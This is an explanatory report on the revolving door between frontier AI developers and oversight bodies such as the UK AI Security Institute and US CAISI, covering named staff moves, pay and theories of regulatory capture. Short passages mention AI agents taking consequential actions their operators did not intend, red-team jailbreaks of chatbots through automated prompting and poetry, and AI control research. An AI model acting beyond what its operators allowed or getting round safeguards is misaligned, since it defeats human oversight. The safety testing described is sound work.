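# Staff secondments and the revolving door between AI developers and oversight bodies

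## What are secondments and the revolving door, and who oversees AI developers?

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a body that oversees an industry and the firms in that industry. Examples are a bank supervisor who joins a bank and a bank's risk manager who becomes a supervisor. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while still employed by another, and is expected to return to their employer. The two overlap when a firm lends staff to the body that oversees it, or that body lends staff to the firm.

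The AI firms at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test those models and advise on their risks. The institutes need people who know how companies train such models and how the models fail, and a good share of those people work, or used to work, for a few developers. So the institutes recruit from the companies whose products they examine, and some of their staff later leave for those companies.

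### The forms of movement

People use "revolving door" for arrangements that vary widely in how closely they tie a person to a company. Asking who pays the person, who directs their daily work, and where they go next helps distinguish these arrangements.

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | Where the person goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent recruitment from industry | The public body | The public body | Nowhere in particular: the post has no end date |
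| Fixed-term "tour of duty" | The public body | The public body | The open job market, on a date known from the start |
| Secondment to a public body | The home employer, though the host may refund it | Mostly the host | Back to the home employer |
| Unpaid leave with a right of return | The public body | The public body | Back to the old employer, if the person chooses |
| Part-time advisory post | The public body for some hours, others for the rest | The public body, for those hours only | Often nowhere: the outside work carries on alongside |
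| Departure to industry | The company | The company | Already there, perhaps dealing with former colleagues |

An engineer on secondment from a developer still depends on that developer for salary and promotion. One on unpaid leave draws a public salary, which appears more independent, but still has a job at the developer to return to. A tour of duty comes with no promise of a job afterwards, but because it has an end date, the person has reason to think about their next employer from the start. Permanent recruitment ends the employment tie, but a former employee may still hold shares in the old company.

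Part-time posts are harder to classify, because much depends on what other work the person does. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported one such appointment in March 2026, that of the technology entrepreneur Henry de Zoete as the British government's part-time adviser on AI and investment. Five months later he became head of the UK's AI institute. His predecessor there, Adam Beaumont, went back to his earlier employer, the intelligence agency GCHQ. GCHQ is part of the state and sells no AI models, so a move of that kind falls outside the revolving door.

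### The bodies that oversee developers

Britain's body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three functions for it: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public on a voluntary basis. The department also said the institute would not be a regulator, would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and would not aim to certify any system as safe. Ministers hoped its tests would give early warning of the most worrying risks.

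By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and access to leading models before their release. The government has since promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026).

AISI's host department and leadership both changed in 2026. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that had founded AISI. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A separate government announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, names the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet as its new home, which combines the prime minister's own office with the core of the Cabinet Office. Under either description, AISI is now much closer to the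 prime minister than before.

De Zoete took over as director in August, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By 30 November, both were writing as directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Jade Leung gave up her full-time role as chief technology officer at the end of September to become vice-chair, which she combines with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

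None of this gave AISI legal powers. It tests models with developers' permission, and a third party can interrupt that access. In October 2026 AISI regained early access to major American models after the White House had barred the UK from the latest ones. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits the reversal to lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who promised at the same time to look at stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, criticised the package in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, saying it contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

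A committee of MPs reached much the same view of the underlying position in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models and of any power to halt a deployment.

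The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Its scientists examine unreleased models, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies it works with. CAISI also studies whether hostile actors could use AI to help develop chemical or biological weapons, or could tamper with the data used to train American systems. Like AISI, it works by agreement and cannot itself fine a developer or stop a release. Its future is also insecure. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte wants a law to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST.

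CAISI lost two directors in about three months. Collin Burns left in the spring of 2026 after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk. Chris Fall replaced him in April and resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. Bennet (*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) reported that Raman had already spent some weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, and that an official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset.

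Broader US oversight of AI is also unsettled. In October President Trump put the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, according to The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force*. The task force's remit includes how companies report breaches and other incidents to the government.

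The EU AI Office has real legal force behind it. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, became its first head in 2024. The office supervises the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on companies that provide general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed in August 2026. Working through the office, the Commission can now:

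- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model;
- fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office helps build the case for a fine, while the Commission makes the formal decision. An official at the office who leans towards a company could therefore directly affect a legal outcome, which no one at AISI or CAISI can do.

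### Judgement without legal power

Staff ties at AISI and CAISI can matter even though neither body can order a company to do anything, because testing involves many choices and other people act on the results.

One choice is what to test, which matters because if no one tests for a risk, there are no findings about it for a company to answer. In 2023, AISI's planned evaluations covered the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and weapons, the strength of models' safeguards, the possible loss of human control, and biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In its 2026 description of itself, AISI's examples of research areas included the first three concerns but not bias and discrimination. Nothing suggests that staff ties were among the reasons for this change, but it shows how much discretion AISI has over what it tests.

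Severity is also a matter of judgement, even when the result is a number. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that, according to AISI's testing, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That figure depends on which tasks the testers choose and what they count as reliable. Narayan also described several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Incidents leave even more room for judgement, because an assessor can read one as a badly configured test or as evidence of a dangerous tendency in the model, and the developer will usually strongly prefer one reading. One of the incidents Narayan listed was AISI's own, alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so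 AISI was not a detached observer of all of them.

The 2023 plan was for AISI to share its findings where it could do so safely, securely and "appropriately", a word that leaves wide discretion over what to publish. The letter of 30 November shows how much the decision to publish can matter. In it, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted their conclusions to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and asked AISI to make the letter public. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and the government said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

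<!-- Correction: the marker label "10DS" just above should read "S13". --> The 10 Downing Street release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, shows that Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, so the letter was one of several influences on him.

In the United States, the Commerce Department has stronger powers over AI developers than CAISI, the institute it oversees. The Financial Express reported that the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. The report does not link the decision to a CAISI finding.

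### Capture, and what staff movement might change

Regulatory capture is the steering of an oversight body's decisions towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Employing many people from the industry does not prove that a body is captured, and a body that employs none can still be captured. AISI and CAISI, for example, need developers' goodwill to see unreleased models, and might soften a finding to keep that goodwill regardless of where their staff used to work. Anyone who blames a lenient judgement on an official's old job has to rule out this explanation first.

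Three common safeguards deal with personal interests. Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it. Divestment means selling or giving up a financial interest that conflicts with a public role. A cooling-off period bars someone from certain jobs or contacts for a set time after they leave a post.

Staff movement could affect how competent an oversight body is, how it judges incidents and how independent it looks to outsiders. The main argument for movement is that it improves competence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee credited AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and argued that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. A tester who has never worked on a frontier model may miss a flaw that a former developer would spot quickly.

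The worry about judgement is that the same former developer might explain the flaw away, out of loyalty, hope of a job or a habit of seeing things as the company does. This would matter most in incidents, because the facts are often incomplete and the company holds many of them.

An oversight body can seem less independent even if its staff's judgement is unaffected. The founders of AISI wanted evaluations free of commercial pressure and a trusted intermediary with deep connections across the industry. Those aims conflict whenever the connection is a person's former job. Burns was reportedly removed from CAISI because of where he had worked before.

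## How much do AI institutes rely on people from developers, and what do they gain?

AISI's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report from May. The report does not say how many came from each. A photo caption describes the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", but that could be true of five people or fifty, and "tech companies" includes firms that have never trained a large model. AISI could give the exact share of staff who came from AI developers, since technical applicants have to submit a CV, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Without that breakdown, the evidence is limited to named individuals.

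### Who has moved

The table separates people who led technical work from people who worked mainly on policy, because they bring different knowledge to a new employer. An evaluator knows how the tests work and what they miss, while a policy official knows how a government makes decisions and who has to agree to them.

| Work | Person | Date | Role before | Role after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Geoffrey Irving | April 2024 | Led safety research teams at OpenAI and later DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist, AISI |
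| Technical | Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Chief scientist, AISI | Founder of a new research nonprofit; adviser to AISI |
| Technical | Paul Christiano | 2024 | Founder of a research nonprofit; at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) |
| Technical | Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Senior technical adviser, CAISI | Board member, OpenAI Foundation; still a CAISI adviser |
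| Technical | Jade Leung | September 2026 | Chief technology officer, AISI, and the prime minister's AI adviser | Vice-chair, AISI; part-time fellow, Hoover Institution |
| Policy | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 | White House economic policy adviser | Director, US AI Safety Institute |
| Policy | Elizabeth Kelly | Left February 2025 | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic (start date unclear) |
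| Policy | Dean Ball | June 2026 | White House technology adviser, then think-tank researcher | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI |
| Policy | Thomas Lind | June 2026 (planned) | Head of policy, White House cyber office | No new employer reported |

Irving is the clearest case of an institute hiring from developers. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he started in government. Such hires don't always return to developers. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit that will research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the Bay Area, so a job at a developer was presumably open to him.

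Christiano took a less direct route from OpenAI to the US institute. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he entered government in 2024, he gave up a role in overseeing Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

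Christiano's move in September 2026 is harder to classify because accounts differ on whether he left CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says on its site that he joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI, but the foundation says he is still a senior technical adviser there and will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If the foundation is right, he holds a government post and a seat on a developer's controlling board at the same time. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he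 was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining.

The table lists only Leung's latest change of role. The Cabinet Office announcement credits her with a leading part in setting up AISI but does not mention where she worked before government.

TIME described Elizabeth Kelly as a former economic policy adviser to President Biden when she became the US institute's first director. She left a year later, after overseeing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile by the conference organiser Concordia, lists her at Anthropic. Her job there, spreading the benefits of AI, is not closely related to safety testing, but her employer is one of the two companies whose models her institute had arranged to test.

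Ball and Lind never worked at an AI institute. Ball was a senior policy adviser in the White House science office, and his new team will shape OpenAI's policy positions and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, between the two jobs, according to Page's *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026). Lind planned to leave the government to spend more time with his family, according to Adevărul's *Administrația Trump, lovită de un val de demisii*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report. He would go through the revolving door only if he later joined a developer.

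Collin Burns and Matt Clifford are also often mentioned. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was still going through onboarding as CAISI's director when the Commerce Department chose someone else. Clifford stepped down as chair of a British research funding agency to join Anthropic in September 2026.

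### Why a list of names gives no rate

The table cannot show what share of the people who oversee AI end up working for the companies, and neither can much longer lists. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had listed 98 senior officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards by 3 August. The project, an American watchdog group, searched for people who had made this move rather than following a fixed group of officials to their next jobs, so the list leaves out anyone who retired or went to work elsewhere, such as at a university or hospital. The 98 would be about 10 per cent of the original group if it had 1,000 senior officials, but under 2.5 per cent if it had 4,000.

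The project also defines the AI industry broadly, including chip-makers, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups. That may suit a study of political influence, which is the group's concern, but it makes the project a poor guide to how many people leave a testing body for a company whose models they tested.

Publicity distorts shorter lists, because an appointment to OpenAI's board makes the news the same day, while a junior tester who leaves AISI for a doctorate probably gets no coverage. Reporters also group different kinds of cases together. Financial News listed Christiano's appointment with those of Ball, Clifford, Rishi Sunak (the former British prime minister, who advises Anthropic) and Chris Liddell (a former White House deputy chief of staff who joined Anthropic's board). Of those five, only Christiano had tested models for a government.

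Measuring how often departing AISI or CAISI staff join developers would require a record of everyone who left over some period and the next job each person took. Three evaluators leaving for developers in one year would be alarming if four people had left in total, but unremarkable if thirty had. The rate should also be compared with that of a similar group, such as machine-learning researchers leaving universities, since many of them join developers too. For recruitment, the useful figure is the share of all new staff whose last employer was a developer, and a handful of famous recruits is very little evidence of that share.

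### Pay and budgets

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The Star reported, and some call the job a "tour of duty". Joining can also mean giving up investments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined. AISI still hires developers' staff despite paying far below the market, but its pay limits it to people who want the work much more than the money.

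AISI pays technical staff a civil-service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and its 28.97 per cent pension contribution applies only to the base. It can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas. Not every role needs security vetting, but the lower levels usually require two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually ten or more. An engineer who moves from San Francisco could start testing models fairly soon but still wait years for a post that requires the higher clearances.

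The Star reports £360 million in government funding for AISI, without giving the period it covers, and about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. AISI's own figure of £66 million a year is a fairer comparison. At the exchange rate in The Star's report, that is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's budget. CAISI's $10 million would cover about 50 salaries at AISI's maximum, with nothing left for computing. A body that small has more reason to rely on a few exceptional people and would also be hurt more when one of them steps back.

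### What the Mythos Preview evaluation required

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to Page, the company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Few outsiders could check the company's claims about its own product. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

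The six days run from Anthropic's announcement, but AISI often sees models before their release, so its testers may have started earlier. The speed still shows that AISI already had the people, the test environments and a process for publishing results. Few governments have any of these, so the episode can reasonably count as evidence of competence. Whether that competence came from former developers depends on the part of the work.

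Testers first need a realistic target. In one AISI test, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. To design such an attack and estimate how long a person would need for it, testers need someone who has broken into networks or defended them, such as a person trained at an intelligence agency or security firm. Experience of training language models helps much less.

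Next, the testers have to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call capability elicitation. They choose the instructions, the tools the model may use and how long it can keep trying. If they choose badly, the model fails at something it can do, and the published result understates the danger. Time at a developer plausibly helps most with this step, because developers' staff spend years learning how to get good performance out of models, and much of what they learn is never published. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he advised colleagues on subjects including elicitation and the details of statistics. He does not mention advising on the Mythos tests. To measure the value of such advice, AISI would have to run the same evaluation with and without it.

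Getting past a model's safeguards is a different skill, and the person who leads that work at AISI did not come from a developer. Xander Davies, who heads the red team that attacks AI systems to expose their weaknesses, joined after attending Harvard, choosing AISI over a tech job in San Francisco. His team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In another exercise, it used a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts until the model stopped refusing. According to The Star, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But outside researchers also regularly find dangerous gaps, including a group of Italian academics who used poetry, so AISI's record is weaker evidence of rare skill than it sounds.

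So in the Mythos case, experience inside a developer probably improved the elicitation, and AISI could have found most of the other skills elsewhere.

The case for hiring former developers is stronger for risks that have not yet materialised. Irving explains that when companies have already deployed a defence, AISI can concentrate on breaking it. But when the institute began to research AI control, meaning methods of keeping a system in check even if it works against its operators, no developer had such defences in place. AISI's researchers had to invent some and then attack them in exercises between two teams. Someone who has managed a team at a developer has a sense of what a company could afford to run on every conversation, which helps in inventing a defence worth attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this general type, though Irving does not claim that AISI's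 research was the reason.

Irving's other early contributions also drew on a research background. Soon after he arrived, AISI set up a team to work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety pledges that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in South Korea. A generalist civil servant could not have done that alone, although a good academic might have. This account is Irving's own, written while he was recruiting for AISI.

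A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their top models, so those who used to work at a developer have to rely on what they remember of their old employer's methods. Irving left DeepMind for AISI around the end of 2023, and Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Their general judgement may well have lasted, but their knowledge of any particular company's methods must have become outdated quickly.

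### Other sources of skill

Intelligence agencies are the most obvious alternative source of staff for cyber work. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director until August 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. In Washington, Lind had held several leadership posts at the National Security Agency, where he specialised in Chinese cyber operations and counterintelligence, according to *Thomas Lind*, a profile by the American intelligence association INSA. People with this background know how capable attackers behave and arrive with security clearance, but they do not usually know why a language model behaves differently after a change in its training.

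Universities supply people who understand models. Yarin Gal, a professor, is a former research director of AISI, and Davies trained as a computer scientist and had no reported career at a developer. But universities mostly cannot offer experience at scale. Irving says that research goes most smoothly inside a company when it needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. He also admits that he used to overestimate how much safety research falls into that category because he had his "AI lab blinders on".

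Contractors can fill a narrow, temporary gap, such as designing a biology test. AISI's careers page mentions consulting contracts as well as secondments, but not how many people work under them or which organisations they come from. Contractors may also have other clients, possibly including developers, so hiring them may not avoid a conflict of interest.

The institute can also train its own people. It gives staff five days a year for learning and development, with money for courses and conferences. That can't replace several years at DeepMind, but the daily work probably teaches more than the courses do, including some things staff couldn't learn at any developer. An AISI tester knows Anthropic's models less deeply than Anthropic's engineers do, but sees unreleased models from several companies and can compare how each of them fails. A junior recruit who stays for three or four years could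 end up better at evaluation than a new arrival from industry. Such recruits are hard to keep because developers will also want to hire them by then.

### Do recruits bring access?

Another argument for hiring from developers is that the recruits' former colleagues will respond to them, so the institute will see models sooner. Events in September 2026 offer a rough test of this.

Early that month Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although similar American bodies had access. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly received none of these either. ITPro relayed a Politico report that the Office of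 the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber office, had asked both companies to withhold their models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had answered ITPro's questions by publication. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, another recent OpenAI model, before its public release.

AISI's loss of early access suggests that personal ties don't decide who sees a model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's new director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to no organisation outside the United States. AISI's ties may have weakened with the change of director and Irving's announcement that year that he was leaving, but a restriction by country leaves little room for former colleagues to help anyway. AISI regained its early access in October, which was credited to a minister's lobbying.

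The American institute's history also suggests that access does not depend on hiring from developers. It secured its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under Kelly, who had come from economic policy. Size does not explain access either, since CAISI's annual budget is about a ninth of AISI's.

Former insiders may help an institute learn more once a developer has given it access, but they do not secure that access. They may know which team holds a particular set of results, or recognise that a polite refusal means the company never ran the test. De Zoete wrote that AISI talks daily to industry partners, including Anthropic, and some of those conversations may go better between people who have worked together.

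### What leaves with an expert

When an evaluator resigns, the institute keeps the code, test environments and written results but loses someone who knows which results to trust. That person may know, for example, which test a model passes by a fluke or which score dropped because somebody changed the tools. A successor cannot simply read up on this before starting, because AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

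AISI has reduced the impact of its two most prominent departures of 2026 by keeping both people on in smaller roles, Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair, but it still has to replace their full-time work. In his farewell, Irving praised the talent already at the institute and urged experienced research directors to apply for his job. AISI has to find his successor under government pay rules while competing with companies that can offer several times as much.

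CAISI's loss is less visible because Christiano keeps his title there. But he was one of its most experienced evaluators, and he can no longer take part in model evaluations, the work he had been doing since 2024. Financial News reported that academics and policy specialists worry about companies recruiting key people, alongside the view that Christiano can still use his expertise on OpenAI's safety committee, where he may influence decisions that no government tester could reach.

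A government can also run short of experts without any developer hiring them. When Lind was preparing to leave the Office of the National Cyber Director in June 2026, it had about 36 staff and was authorised to have up to 75, according to Adevărul. He was among its most technically capable officials and had helped to write the president's new executive order on AI security, which the office was about to implement. His former deputy had left the week before, and the director, Sean Cairncross, had taken the job with no background in cybersecurity. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Lind's exit as a further drain on the administration's technical staff. Three months later, the office was reportedly deciding which governments could test the newest American models.

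## How could a past or future employer affect an official's judgement?

An official's personal interests can distort a finding only if other people have trouble checking it. Economists often describe this problem with three parties. A government wants to know how a firm behaves, an agency finds out, and the government has to rely on the agency's report. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) uses a three-level model of this kind to review research on capture, alongside models of revolving doors, lobbying and coercive pressure. AI institutes fit the description well, because a minister who reads that a model's safeguards work cannot rerun the tests.

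A past or future employer could affect an official's judgement in five ways. The official might do favours for a future employer, try to impress one by being rigorous, share a former employer's assumptions, own shares in it, or collect confidential knowledge that a new employer would value.

### Favours for a future job

The favour hypothesis is that officials go easy on firms to get jobs there. Brezis and Weiss (1997) treat such a job as an implicit bribe. In their model, a firm that cannot safely pay an official in cash offers a later post that pays more than the official could earn elsewhere. The firm gains if lax regulation is worth more to it than the job costs. A higher government salary does not change the official's behaviour in office, because the official receives it whether they are strict or lenient.

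An official who is lenient in the hope of a later job has to trust the firm, which could then hire someone else. But firms hire in public, and De Chiara and Schwarz argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023) that a firm that hires lenient officials shows everyone still in office that it rewards leniency. Nobody has to discuss terms, so there may be no message or meeting for an investigator to find. They also conclude that ordinary anti-corruption policies do little against the revolving door.

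AI developers' hiring record is too short and too mixed to show officials clearly whether leniency would help them get hired. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while publicly criticising the industry's progress on safety, and an AISI tester who saw this would be unlikely to conclude that OpenAI hires only lenient people.

Officials can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to jobs. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that public-spirited officials may give way to interest groups to avoid criticism and keep their mistakes hidden. This explanation fitted her data on American electricity regulators better than capture did. A tester might soften a finding because the developer would dispute it loudly.

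### Rigour as a job application

Under the expertise hypothesis, firms hire officials for proven skill, which rewards rigorous work in office. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gave two reasons why the prospect of an industry job might improve regulation. Officials who study the industry to become more employable may also get better at their present job. They may also regulate more aggressively to show the firm how much they know. At an AI institute, a tester might do this by finding a flaw that the developer's own staff had missed. The developer often sees the result even if the public never does, so a potential employer can still see the tester's skill.

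Che's model also implies that the hope of a corrupt bargain can increase an official's effort. An official who hopes to sell a firm their silence must first find information the firm wants hidden, so they may monitor it harder. Some of those deals fail, and the government then gets information that a less corrupt but lazier official would never have found. An AI institute could hardly plan around this effect.

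*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) also finds that revolving doors can be beneficial, but for a different reason. A utility cannot undo its investment in a power station if the regulator later cuts prices, so it needs some confidence in how the regulator will behave. Salant modelled the relationship as a repeated game. Firms have very little incentive to invest when managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together. Staggered terms can improve firms' performance, and so can revolving doors, because an official who may later work for the utility has a reason not to ruin it. These improvements depend on each side responding to what has happened before.

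The nearest parallel in AI is probably access, since a developer that expects fair treatment may give testers more of it. But the gain in Salant's model comes from better-performing firms, and critics of the revolving door fear that officials will be reluctant to harm a future employer. Che's result is closer to what an AI institute needs. Neither model measures how often real officials behave this way.

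The rigour that impresses employers may also differ from the rigour the public needs. Finding a clever way past a chatbot's safeguards looks good in a job interview, while months of careful checks that find nothing probably do not. An ambitious tester could therefore work hard at getting past safeguards and neglect the careful checks.

The revolving door also helps recruitment. De Chiara and Schwarz note that officials may accept lower salaries because they expect well-paid industry jobs later. AISI may be able to hire at £145,000 or less partly because of these prospects, which also create the risk of favours.

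### The career incentive in numbers

A simple model can cover both hypotheses. Let *s* be how strict an official is, and *p(s)* the chance, as the official sees it, of later getting an industry job. The job pays *W* a year, and staying in government pays *w*. The official's expected future pay is then:

*w + p(s) × (W − w)*

A small increase in strictness changes an official's expected pay by *p′(s) × (W − w)* per unit, where *p′(s)* is the change in the chance of an industry job for each extra unit of strictness, *W* is the pay in that job and *w* is the official's pay without it. Industry usually pays more, so *W − w* is usually positive and the direction of the incentive depends on *p′(s)*. If employers reward leniency, *p′(s)* is negative and strictness lowers the official's expected pay. If they reward skill, and strict work displays it, *p′(s)* is positive and strictness raises expected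 pay.

For example, an official on £145,000 might be able to earn £600,000 at a developer. If one strict report changes the chance of getting that job by 10 percentage points, the incentive is 0.10 × £455,000, or £45,500 for each year in the job. That is nearly a third of the official's current salary. It favours leniency if a strict report lowers the chance of a job, and rigour if it raises it. Both the industry salary and the 10 points are assumptions. If the chance changed by one point, the incentive would be £4,550 a year. With a 10-point change and an industry salary of £2 million, it would be £185,500 a year.

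Most officials also care about getting the answer right. Suppose that moving a distance *d* from their honest judgement costs them *(k/2) × d²*, in guilt, effort or risk of exposure. If *p′(s)* is constant, the official does best by shifting their judgement by:

*d = p′(s) × (W − w) / k*

The shift is small when *k* is large, as it would be for a tester with clear logs and colleagues who will repeat the test. It is larger when *k* is small, for example when an official has to decide from incomplete facts whether an incident was a fluke. The same job offer could therefore influence the written explanation of a test score without changing the score itself.

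Developers may want people who can find real flaws but avoid those they consider hostile. The chance of a job, *p(s)*, would then rise with strictness up to a point and fall beyond it, so career incentives would make a timid official tougher and a very strict one softer.

### Cultural capture

A former employer can influence an official even if the official wants nothing from it. This can happen through cultural capture, a bias that comes from sharing an industry's assumptions and social circle, without any exchange of favours. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, used it to explain why American financial regulators so often sided with banks before the crisis that began in 2007. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, or people in their social networks.

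Kwak drew on experiments in which arbitrary labels changed behaviour. In one, participants gave more money to members of their own group and were less likely to punish them. In another, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. These small, low-stakes games are weak evidence of how much group membership or status would influence a regulator.

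Kwak argues that the revolving door encourages a shared identity because regulators and the industry's representatives are largely the same people at different points in their careers. He writes that in 2010 the team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's existing regulator.

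Recruitment can also produce the opposite bias. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people with strong views about protecting the environment. AISI may be more like that agency than like a bank regulator. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called it the first organisation he had worked in that was so uniformly full of people taking AI seriously. Someone who has given up a large salary to look for dangers in AI may well identify more with that mission than with an old employer.

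Former developers might help an institute avoid deferring to industry because of its status. AI policy experts raised concerns about status in seven of the 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). One expert said that industry figures promote "the builders" as the people who really understand AI and are therefore not worried about it. An official who has built such systems can answer this claim from experience, even if they still have friends at the company.

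Irving gives a rare first-hand account of assumptions shared within AI labs. He had expected that leaving DeepMind for government would mean giving up safety research to advise on policy. He now calls that "a bad take" and says he had his "AI lab blinders on". He also writes that companies' safety work tends to stay within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink".

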